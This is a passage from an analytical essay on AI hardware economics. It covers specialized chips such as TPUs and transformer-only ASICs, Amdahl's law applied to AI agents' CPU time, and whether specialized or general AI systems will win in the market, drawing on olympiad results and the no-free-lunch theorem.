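A newer example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It has unusual steps that route each group of neurons' results according to how well they match the results of other groups. Hooker cites researchers who found that these steps ran reasonably well on CPUs but extremely slowly on GPUs and TPUs. The idea would therefore have seemed impractical to anyone who tried it on the usual hardware, whatever its merits. This doesn't show that capsule networks were a good idea, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how a failed idea would have done on different chips.

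*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Chips optimized for today's transformers could lead researchers to neglect this method, although the paper presents this only as a possibility.

Hooker cites an estimate that a chip pays off only if its use lasts more than three years. Designers therefore build for operations that are already popular, and researchers then prefer networks that run fast on the resulting chips. New ideas can still influence chip design, but they are most at risk before they have been shown to work. For example, chip makers began to support networks with many of their weights removed after researchers had shown that these networks still worked well.

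The rise of transformers fits this account. A recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next, while a transformer processes all the words of its input at once. Transformers could therefore make better use of parallel chips and learn from much more data. The largest change in Google's workload was thus a shift towards models that suited the hardware better.

The TPU is one of the best examples of the rule that specialized chips win on stable workloads, but TPUs and GPUs helped create the stability they benefit from. The cause of that stability doesn't matter to a chip buyer, as long as the task lasts. But the TPU is weaker evidence about tasks that don't adapt to the tools people have for them.

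### The bets of 2025 and 2026

Chip makers now disagree about how much of a neural network they can safely fix in hardware. The table lists their approaches from most flexible to most rigid.

| Chip | What is fixed | Reported gain | Change in models that would hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | Threads that run in step, plus small matrix units | Baseline for the others | Heavy branching with little parallel work |
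| Google TPUs, Amazon's Trainium | Large grids for matrix multiplication | TPU v4: 1.2–1.7 times as fast as an A100 | A shift away from large matrix multiplications |
| Inference chips such as the Groq 3 LPX | A design for generating tokens quickly | 4 times as fast as a competing system | Methods that produce many tokens per reading of the weights |
| Etched's Sohu | The structure of a transformer | 20 times as fast as an H100 | A successor to the transformer |
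| Taalas's HC1 | The weights of one model | About 17,000 tokens a second for one user | Any better model |

NVIDIA's deal for Groq's technology and staff suggests that even the leading GPU maker saw an advantage in separate hardware for decoding. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is moving in the same direction. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was helping to design its own inference chip, with Samsung as the reported manufacturer.

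An inference chip would be useless to a company that only trains models, but demand for inference is unlikely to disappear. The greater risk to such a chip is a change in how models decode. A chip with very fast memory has its largest advantage when the model reads all its weights to produce a single token. Peake describes speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little compute and has the main model check them in one pass. Each reading of the weights then supports more arithmetic, which GPUs are good at. Text diffusion would increase the arithmetic per reading even further.

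Etched, a Californian startup, announced Sohu in June 2024 as a chip that could run only transformers. The company claimed that a server with eight of them would generate over 500,000 tokens a second on a model with 70 billion parameters, as much as 160 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. That comparison is now dated. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the H100 had fallen to less than 10% of NVIDIA's AI revenue by January 2026, and the newer B300 brought in most of that revenue. Etched's bet on the transformer itself looks safer because transformers have now lasted nine years, though a similar bet on recurrent networks would probably have looked just as safe in 2016.

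Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has taken specialization furthest. Its HC1 chip, presented in February 2026, has the weights of one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits, so it doesn't have to fetch them from memory. An A100 that reads 8 gigabytes of weights for each token could give one user at most 250 tokens a second, while Taalas reports about 17,000 for the HC1. The comparison favors Taalas because the A100 dates from 2020, but avoiding these memory reads is a sound physical reason for the gain.

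The drawback is that each new model needs a new chip. Taalas says it can turn a model into hardware in two months. If that is right, and the gain is 10-fold, a model has to stay in use for about 2.2 months before the chip does more work than a general one. The cost of each new version and the time needed to install it would raise that minimum. Such a chip could suit a translation device or a toy whose owner never expects an update, but it is a poor choice for a company that competes on having the newest model.

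Peake's list of designs that have won real deployment consists of GPUs, the grid-based TPU and Trainium, Groq's processors, and Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, which OpenAI uses for inference. The list does not include Etched or Taalas.

### Who owns which chips

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents. This unit is the number of H100 chips that would match the performance of a given set of chips. The world total passed 15 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, more than any other company. TPUs supply around three-quarters of Google's share. The TPUs Google holds therefore provide nearly a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity, or close to 3 million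 H100 equivalents.

Most of the rest is probably NVIDIA GPUs, since all the other large cloud companies rely mainly on them. Epoch AI counts chips from NVIDIA, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, and believes these five groups cover the vast majority of dedicated AI computing. It leaves out the custom chips of Meta and Microsoft, which make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Chips built only for transformers or for a single model aren't among the five groups, so they can't yet account for much.

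Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that ownership differs from use, because most leading AI developers rent their chips. The shares also reflect more than technical merit, since NVIDIA had its software and customers in place years before most of its competitors had a chip to sell.

NVIDIA argues that one programmable chip, the GPU, can train and run transformers, draw graphics and simulate physics. Each generation adds faster circuits without changing how programmers use the chip. If a new kind of network appears, the owner can try it the same day. NVIDIA earns its money from such chips, so it has a financial incentive to stress how uncertain the future of AI is.

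Google argues that designing chips, networks, software and models together lets it get much more computing from each watt and dollar. Vahdat argues that electrical power, as well as chip supply, now limits data centres. A custom chip can also be worthwhile for a large company even if it is no faster, because the company avoids paying NVIDIA's profit margin. Google has a growing commercial interest in promoting TPUs. For years it built them mainly for itself, but Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 customers, some of whom install TPUs in their own data centres.

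The largest buyers don't have to accept either argument completely, because they can use several kinds of chip. Peake reports that Anthropic runs Claude on over a million Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs. A company that can move its models between chips has less to lose when one kind becomes outdated, but it has to pay programmers to keep the software working on all of them.

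## Chips that combine general cores with specialized units

Large AI companies spread their work over several kinds of chip. A phone does much the same on a single chip, called a system-on-chip, which holds CPU cores, a GPU, memory controllers and many specialized units. The CPU cores run the phone, but they do only a small part of the arithmetic during a video call.

### A video call, unit by unit

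Phones differ in the details, but each frame of a call takes roughly this path.

| Unit | Work during the call |
|---|---|
| Image signal processor | Fills in missing colours (each camera pixel measures only red, green or blue), removes noise and corrects the brightness |
| Neural-network unit | Separates the caller from the background |
| GPU | Blurs the background and draws the app's buttons |
| Video encoder | Compresses the frame |
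| Audio processor | Removes echo from the microphone's signal |
| Modem | Turns outgoing data into radio signals, and incoming signals into data |
| Video decoder | Rebuilds the other caller's frames |
| Display controller | Combines both videos and the buttons into one picture for the screen |

The CPU runs the operating system and the calling app. When the call starts, the CPU reserves memory for the frames and writes settings into each unit, including where to read its input and write its output. The units then move most of the pixels themselves. When one finishes a frame, it signals the CPU, which starts the next. The CPU also divides the compressed video into packets and lowers the picture quality if the network slows down.

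The CPU also handles any work that no specialized unit covers. The video format AV1 dates from 2018, but no iPhone had a circuit for decoding it until the iPhone 15 Pro in 2023. During those five years, an iPhone app could still decode AV1 in software on the CPU, though this drained the battery faster.

General cores take up little of a mobile chip. *21st Century Computer Architecture* reports that specialized units took up half of the main chip in the newest iPad in 2012. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that CPU cores covered less than 20% of an iPhone chip by 2018, and that their share had held steady or fallen over eight generations. These figures are old, and accelerators don't fill all the rest of a phone chip, which also holds shared memory and connections.

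### Dark silicon

Each new generation of manufacturing roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area. Until about 2004, it also roughly halved the power each transistor used, but since then that power has fallen more slowly. Suppose a transistor's power at a given clock rate falls by only 30% per generation. After four generations, a chip of the same size has 16 times as many transistors, and each uses about a quarter of the original power. Running them all would take almost four times as much power as the chip can handle, so only about a quarter can run at full speed at once. Engineers call the part that must stay off "dark silicon".

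A video encoder is often a better use of the dark area than more CPU cores. With more cores, the chip would lack the power to run them all at full speed. Running every core more slowly would help with work that splits into parallel pieces, but it would slow down everything else. The encoder uses little power while idle, and during a call it encodes video with a small fraction of the energy a CPU would need.

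The phone maker still pays to manufacture the part of the chip that holds the encoder, even if the owner never makes a video call. But a unit inside a larger chip needs no package or memory of its own, and its design cost is spread over every phone that contains the chip. A unit can therefore be worth including even if its task is too small to justify a separate chip.

Dark silicon reduced the trade-off in adding specialized units, but it was probably not the only reason for adding them. Thompson and Spanuth stress battery life, which would be a reason to include a low-energy video decoder even if a chip could run all its transistors at once. They also mention that Apple employed hundreds of programmers to keep apps compatible across iPhone generations, a continuing cost of this design.

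### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that the part of a task that engineers leave unimproved limits what they can gain by speeding up the rest. Suppose a specialized unit takes over work that used to fill a fraction p of the total time, and does it s times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole task then becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a task that needs 100 seconds on a CPU, of which 90 seconds are work that an accelerator can do. With an accelerator that is 100 times as fast, p is 0.9 and s is 100.

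| Hardware | Work left on the CPU | Work for the accelerator | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU alone | 10 s | 90 s | 100 s | 1× |
| Accelerator 100 times as fast | 10 s | 0.9 s | 10.9 s | 9.2× |
| Accelerator 1,000 times as fast | 10 s | 0.09 s | 10.09 s | 9.9× |
| Accelerator 100 times as fast, CPU twice as fast | 5 s | 0.9 s | 5.9 s | 16.9× |

With the accelerator, the CPU accounts for 92% of the remaining time. Making the accelerator another ten times as fast saves less than a second, while doubling the CPU's speed saves five seconds. Even an infinitely fast accelerator could not make the whole task more than ten times as fast as it was on the CPU alone.

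The formula assumes that the CPU and the accelerator run one at a time. In a video call their work overlaps, since the encoder can compress one frame while the camera's processor prepares the next. Overlap shortens the total time, but the task in the table would still need the CPU for ten seconds.

The formula also assumes that the task stays the same. People often use a faster accelerator to run a larger neural network, and then the CPU's share of the time may not grow.

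### Where an AI agent's time goes

AI agents are a recent test of Amdahl's law. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses other programs as tools. A coding agent, for example, might generate a command to run a program's tests. The model runs on a GPU or similar chip, but the tests usually run on a CPU, inside an isolated environment called a sandbox. The model needs the results before it can choose the next step.

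Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and a slower NVIDIA GPU, and the other had a 72-core NVIDIA CPU and a faster GPU. The table shows how much of the total time went to tools for four of the five kinds of agent.

| Agent's task | Work outside the model | Share with slower GPU | Share with faster GPU |
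|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Running commands and programs | 25% and 38% on two benchmarks | up to 65% |
| Answering questions from 115 gigabytes of documents | Searching the documents | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry with heavy molecules | Calculating the molecules' shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Solving maths problems | Everything except the model, including calls to an online calculator | about 12% | 23% |

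The share of time spent outside the model rose when the GPU improved, as the law predicts. If the coding agent's 38% and 65% come from the same benchmark, and its tools took equally long on both machines, the model's part became three times as fast but the whole task only 1.7 times as fast. An infinitely fast GPU would have made the whole task 2.6 times as fast. For the fifth agent, which searched the web, the share of time spent summarizing pages on the CPU instead fell from 48–55% to 40–45%, probably because page download times varied so much.

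These shares may be higher than in typical commercial use. Raj and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which answer faster than the largest models, so tools take up a larger share of the time. Some of the team work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

Other teams found a similar range. In Park, Liu and colleagues' *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took 13% to 48% of the time, and the program that connects the model to its tools took up to another 9%. Chang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten agents, most of them with large models, in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026). In five of them, work outside the language model took at least as much time as the model. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, the sandbox alone took over 70% of the time. The highest share was 90%, for an agent that runs machine-learning experiments,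 but its sandbox had GPUs, so this figure is weak evidence about CPUs.

On the coding tasks in *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the sandbox and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, the model took 40–45%, and tools took 13–24%. Operators could reduce the startup time by keeping sandboxes ready.

A faster CPU also helps less than these shares suggest. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), Adiletta, Ji and colleagues recorded a model's answers to 39 command-line tasks and replayed them, so that every run issued the same commands. Excluding the model's time, the tasks ran only 1.15 times as fast when the CPU's clock rate rose from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz. By Amdahl's law, only about a quarter of the non-model time depended on the clock rate. Giving the agent four cores instead of one made it 3–5% faster, and quadrupling the clock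 rate of the shared cache and its connections reduced the time by less than 5%. Much of the remaining time was probably spent waiting for storage, downloads or timers.

The CPU mattered more when eight agents ran at once, one for each main core. The same increase in clock rate then made the work 1.34 times as fast, which implies that nearly half the running time depended on the clock rate. Adiletta and colleagues also cite another team's experiment, in which going from two cores to eight cut the delay on one question-answering task by a factor of 13. Because the number of cores only quadrupled, the size of the gain suggests that requests had been queuing for the CPU.

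A single agent may therefore need only a modest CPU, while a company that runs thousands of agents needs many cores. Park and colleagues found that sandboxes are mostly idle but need a lot of computing in short bursts, so operators have to provide for many bursts at once. *SwarmX* (2026) describes an agent cluster with several million CPU cores and nearly a thousand GPUs. That is thousands of cores per GPU, compared with 64 and 72 in the machines that Raj and colleagues tested.

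### Rising demand for server CPUs

CPU sales have risen sharply as companies deploy more agents. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at Intel's data-centre and AI division rose 78% from a year earlier to $7.3 billion, its strongest growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Intel could not make enough CPUs to meet demand, and Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, names agents as one big driver of that demand. Hsiao reports in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (2026) that Chinese cloud companies have come under pressure to sign long-term supply commitments.

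Within three months, AMD, which sells both CPUs and GPUs, raised its forecast for the 2030 server CPU market from just over $120 billion to about $220 billion. AMD attributes the change to AI agents (Wang, 2026, *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*).

Revenue is an imperfect measure of this demand, because a shortage can raise prices as well as volumes, and companies are building data centres for other reasons too. AMD also benefits if investors and customers expect a large market.

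The forecasts also do not show buyers returning from accelerators to CPUs. *AMD Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that AMD expects the accelerator market to grow by more than 55% a year, reaching about $1.4 trillion by 2030, and the server CPU market to grow by more than 50% a year. CPUs would then make up about 14% of the combined market.

Still, the growth is evidence against Thompson and Spanuth's expectation that specialized chips would take revenue from CPUs. Every accelerator that runs agents creates more work for CPUs, so spending on specialized chips can also increase spending on general ones.

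### What directing contributes

Phones and AI data centres have largely come to combine general and specialized hardware. The CPU directs the work because it can run an operating system and any other program, while specialized units do most of the arithmetic.

A slow CPU holds back the whole system, even when it is directing faster units. In the 100-second example, halving the CPU's speed would nearly double the time with the accelerator, from 10.9 to 20.9 seconds. A CPU can also send work to the wrong unit. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) measured 19 AI tools and found that only 11 clearly ran better on a GPU. One ran better on the CPU because moving its data to the GPU took too long. Existing software still runs every tool that can use a GPU on the GPU by default.

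Better scheduling can raise output without faster chips. When *SwarmX* replaced the software that assigned agents' requests to machines in its production cluster, the cluster could handle up to twice as many requests within the same limits on delay.

With AI agents, it is less clear which chip controls the work. Raj and colleagues distinguish agents in which an ordinary program on the CPU determines the next step from those in which the language model does. In the second kind, the GPU computes the decision, and the CPU carries it out by starting the tool and returning its output.

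Engineers could move more of this control work to the GPU to avoid repeated trips between the two chips. *Ready Cohorts* (2026) considers several ways to do so and rates a GPU reserved for control as the weakest starting point. Its experiments did not show that such a GPU would be busy enough, or replace enough CPU work, to justify reserving it.

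## The argument from specialized chips to specialized AI

A TPU outperforms a CPU at multiplying tables of numbers, and a mining ASIC outperforms a GPU at mining. Carried over to AI, this record suggests an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that covers many tasks does each one worse than a system that spends the same resources on that task alone.
2. For each task, buyers choose the system that does it best for the money.
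3. Specialized AI systems will therefore beat general ones, one task at a time.

The evidence from chips supports the first premise for regular, parallel tasks, but much less for tasks that spend most of their time waiting for memory. The second premise leaves out some conditions. Somebody has to build the specialized system, find enough buyers to cover its fixed cost, and finish before the task changes or the general system catches up. Lisp machines, for example, found too few buyers.

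### Who argues for specialized AI

In *The Singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued mainly from economics. Modern economies depend on an extreme division of labour, and engineers had automated human skills one at a time, from arithmetic and logic to accounting and typesetting. Even if a general intelligence could exist, he wrote, specialized machines "would soundly beat it in the marketplace".

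Most of these computing examples don't show special-purpose hardware beating general-purpose hardware. Companies did their accounts on mainframes and set type on personal computers, and both were general-purpose machines running specialized programs. Szabo also expected learning programs to remain very limited in fields that computers can't simulate accurately. Language models have weakened that claim, because they learn from text and don't need such simulations.

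Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make a more detailed case. Their team includes Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta. They argue that a fixed amount of energy, spread over more tasks, leaves less for each. They also draw on the finding from biology that an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. Finally, they expect markets to eliminate AI systems that perform too poorly in the fields that matter, as markets do with weak companies.

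The argument's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which set a new standard of accuracy by specializing in that task. But AlphaFold's competitors were other specialized methods, so its success doesn't show how a general AI with the same resources would have done.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* adds arguments from economics and security. Adam Smith's pin factory divided the making of a pin into eighteen operations, and each division raised output. In software, a component that does one job needs few permissions, so a hacker who takes it over can do less damage. The narrow purpose of SHA-256, the function that Bitcoin miners compute, has helped researchers examine it thoroughly for decades. The security arguments favor specialized systems even if those systems perform no better than general ones.

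The paper also cites David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which implies that a weaker producer can still be useful to a stronger one. Suppose that in an hour a general AI can check 10 contracts or translate 40 pages, while a specialized one can check 2 contracts or translate 30 pages. If each has its own computer, the specialized AI should translate, which frees the general AI to check contracts. But Ricardo's theory assumes that each country has its own workers, who don't move abroad. AI systems can run on the same chips, so an owner who can run the general AI on both computers would get more of either kind of work.

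None of these papers bases its argument on chips. *A Case for Specialisation* mentions a CPU's circuits only to illustrate that any general ability consists of many specialized operations. Still, chips provide the best measurements for the first premise. The pin factory and the specialized organism show that specialization can be an advantage, but not how much a general AI would lose by covering more tasks.

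### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem. In its best-known form, from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, it concerns search. A problem is a function f that gives each of a finite number of options one of a finite number of values. An algorithm tries options one at a time, never the same one twice, and sees each value before it chooses the next option. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of tries m, and any sequence y of m values,

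Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible function f. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates this in terms of probability: if every function is equally likely, the values found have the same probability distribution whichever algorithm does the searching. On average, then, no algorithm finds better values than random guessing.

For example, suppose each of three boxes may or may not hold a prize, which makes eight possible arrangements. Anna opens boxes 1 and 2, and Ben opens boxes 3 and 1. The table counts the arrangements in which each finds at least one prize.

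| Arrangements | Anna succeeds | Ben succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Four with a prize in box 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Four without a prize in box 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All eight | 6 | 6 |

They do equally well over all the arrangements. If somebody always puts a prize in box 3, Ben's method is better, and his poor results in the other four arrangements don't matter.

A similar theorem applies to learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it for problems with two possible labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Any learner gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over every possible way of labelling the data. Nearly all of those labellings are random, so the examples a learner has seen don't help it predict the rest.

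The theorem therefore doesn't rank AI systems on the problems people have. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version. All algorithms do equally well on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to have this property. If a delivery company randomly shuffled the lengths of all its possible routes, for example, the result would hardly ever match a real map.

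Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the theorem rules out a system that is best at every possible problem. But a general AI need not be worse than specialized ones at useful tasks, because it could do badly only on random problems that nobody needs to solve. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the theorem "uninteresting" for this reason, although it takes seriously the idea that general AI might be far weaker than specialized AI. The post raises the possibility of a more restrictive theorem for the problems that matter, but doesn't offer one.

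The theorem also leaves out the main advantage of specialized chips. A TPU does the same multiplications as a CPU in less time and with less energy, but Wolpert and Macready count how many solutions an algorithm tries and exclude computing time.

Supporters of general AI can also misuse the No Free Lunch theorem. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the assumption of equally likely problems was a mathematical tool rather than a claim about the world. But showing that real problems aren't equally likely doesn't establish which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well when it fits the problems it is used on, so supporters of general AI need to show that very different tasks share a structure one system can exploit.

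Simplicity is one candidate for that shared structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the theorem to argue that general-purpose algorithms don't exist, and discusses Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as a reply. Goldblum and colleagues support this reply with experiments. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Fewer than one in a thousand random strings of bits can be shortened by even 11 bits, but the real data they studied could be compressed a great deal. Neural networks also tend toward simple patterns. When the team rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, networks designed for photographs could still learn from them.

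Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind assume a preference for simple problems rather than prove it. The objection is mathematically fair, but Goldblum and colleagues' measurements give some reason to accept the assumption. Their results weaken the first premise but do not refute it, because they show that one kind of learner suits many tasks, and a company could still get better results by training a separate copy of that learner for each task than by training one shared model.

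### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 LeCun argued in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they can't remember and explore enough possible moves, and computers beat them easily.

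Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said that a general system can in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

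Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains can in theory compute anything, real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general, they argue, because they can't see the rest.

Neither side's argument settles whether general or specialized AI would win in a market. Hassabis's argument resembles Turing's argument about universal machines, which left out speed. Speed is one of the main reasons companies buy TPUs. LeCun's argument shows that no system can do everything well, but a general AI only needs to do well on tasks that somebody will pay for.

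The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outdo people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. A single system that met this goal would count as general AI under the definition used here, because it could learn a wide range of tasks.

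They expect such a system to have specialized parts. Many large language models already send each token through only some of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as specialization inside the model. The customer still uses one system, much as a phone owner buys one chip that contains a video encoder and a neural-network unit. So even if specialized parts do each task best, the company that sells the combined system may win the market.

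### The bitter lesson

In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that methods which make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but distinguish using human knowledge of a field from focusing a system on that field, so the lesson does not necessarily predict that general AI will win. As computing power grows, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but they could still get better results by training it only on proteins.

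Sutton's bitter lesson is an argument against building human knowledge into AI by hand, but it is compatible with specialized AI. One of his examples is Deep Blue's massive search, which ran partly on chips built only for chess. Stockfish now relies on a neural network instead of mostly handwritten rules, but it still only plays chess.

### The break-even model applied to AI

The break-even model for chips compares a specialized chip's constant lead with the average performance of general-purpose chips as they improve. Applying it to AI means replacing the yearly improvement of general-purpose chips with the yearly improvement of general AI models at a given task. The break-even model then predicts that general AI will overtake specialized AI while general models improve quickly, and that specialized AI will gain ground if their improvement slows.

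Performance has to be defined differently for AI than for chips, because a model that answers 90% of questions correctly isn't twice as good as one that answers 45%. Cost at equal quality is a better measure. If a specialized AI does a job for $1 and a general one does it equally well for $10, the specialized AI has a 10-fold lead.

Suppose a company can spend the same amount on either a specialized system that it will use for two years or two years of access to whichever general model is newest. The table shows the chip formula's results for two invented rates of improvement.

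| Yearly improvement of general models | Time to match a 2-fold lead | Time to match a 10-fold lead | Lead needed for a two-year purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.1 years | 3.6-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 1.3-fold |

The formula assumes that the specialized system never improves. This is often wrong for AI, since a developer can retrain a specialized model or rebuild it from a newer general one.

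### Programming contests

Competitive programming offers some of the best evidence, because developers have entered both kinds of system in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. OpenAI describes one such comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It trained o1, a general model, further on programming problems, then added a hand-designed procedure for the contest. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

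On Codeforces, a contest website with chess-style player ratings, these changes raised the rating from 1,673 to 2,214. OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2,724 without the hand-designed procedure. At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the same as the median contestant. When OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems under the same 50-submission limit, it scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the answers.

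This fits the prediction that fast-improving general models overtake specialized ones. However, o3 also received much more training than o1, so the comparison doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved in a specialized model. It does suggest that specialized AI can fall behind because, as with microprocessors, a developer can justify investing more in a product that serves more customers.

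By 2026, specialized systems were doing very well again. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained two of its general models, Nano and Ultra, on solutions written by other companies' general models to produce the specialized versions Nano-CC and Ultra-CC. The table shows the share of points each model earned at the 2025 olympiad with one attempt per problem.

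| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | General | 21.7% |
| Nano-CC | Specialized | 48.5% |
| Ultra | General | 45.5% |
| Ultra-CC, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Specialized | 50.7% |
| Ultra-CC, taught by GLM-5.2 | Specialized | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |

The first premise holds when the starting model is the same, since special training improved both Nano and Ultra. Special training also saved computation, as Nano-CC scored slightly higher than Ultra while using 3 billion parameters per token instead of 55 billion. If their answers are about equally long, Nano-CC used roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic.

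But every specialized model scored below the general model used to train it. A buyer who wanted the best result from a single attempt would have chosen GLM-5.2, while one who cared about cost might have preferred Nano-CC.

At the 2026 olympiad, Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. It entered unofficially and used up to 760 GPUs, but had the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It worked on each problem in five rounds. In each round, it wrote up to 200 programs (1,000 in the last), submitted ten, and used their scores to write better ones. To produce so many programs in time, NVIDIA used a compressed version of the model that was 3.7 times as fast but scored only 52.8% with single attempts on the 2025 problems.

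Much of the specialization was therefore in the procedure around the model. That procedure can also help a general model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar procedure to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Ficek and colleagues compare Ultra-CC's 2026 score with those of human contestants, but don't show how GLM-5.2 would have scored with the same procedure and GPUs.

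Results also depend heavily on how much effort a model is allowed to spend. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), the general model GPT-5.5 scored below the average olympiad contestant on all but one of the tasks tested. It ran at medium effort with one attempt per task, while the contestants had five hours for three tasks and were allowed 50 submissions per task.

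### Evidence from other fields

Finance provides an early example of general AI overtaking specialized AI. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on a mixture of financial and general text. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out the same month and did better on several of the same financial tests. GPT-4 probably cost far more to train, so its better results may be due more to a larger budget than to generality.

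General-purpose and specialized AI have tied on one mathematics test. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the investor Deedy Das gave four AI systems the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. General models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI all scored 42 out of 42, and so did a system from Axiom Math, a company that specializes in mathematics. Because 42 is the maximum score, the test can't show whether either kind is better.

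Chess favours specialized AI more clearly. The rules don't change, and Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop. A language model with 31 billion parameters needs about 31 billion multiplications for every token it writes, so it would use far more computing per move even if it learned to play equally well. But a general AI with access to a computer can run Stockfish and play its moves, so the specialized program need not replace the general AI.

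Google DeepMind's hurricane model is another successful specialized system. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the forecaster Michael Lowry reported that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. But the comparison was with human forecasters and other weather models, so like AlphaFold's success, it is little evidence of how specialized AI compares with general AI.

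None of these cases shows what would happen if progress in general models slowed, because those models kept improving quickly from 2023 to 2026. The chip model predicts that specialized AI would become more competitive, but it may overstate the effect. Ultra-CC's score rose from 50.7% to 59.4% when NVIDIA switched to a better general model as its teacher, so specialized models trained this way would probably improve more slowly too. Small, cheap ones such as Nano-CC might benefit most, since general models would take longer to match their lower cost.

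## Where AI systems differ from chips

Applying the break-even model to AI assumes that each part of a chip's economics has a counterpart in AI. The table lists the closest counterparts.

| Chips | Closest counterpart in AI | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Trained model | A model can learn, and can write other programs |
| Fixed design cost | Cost of training | Training for one task can also improve others |
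| Manufacturing cost per copy | Computing cost per answer | Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it does not |
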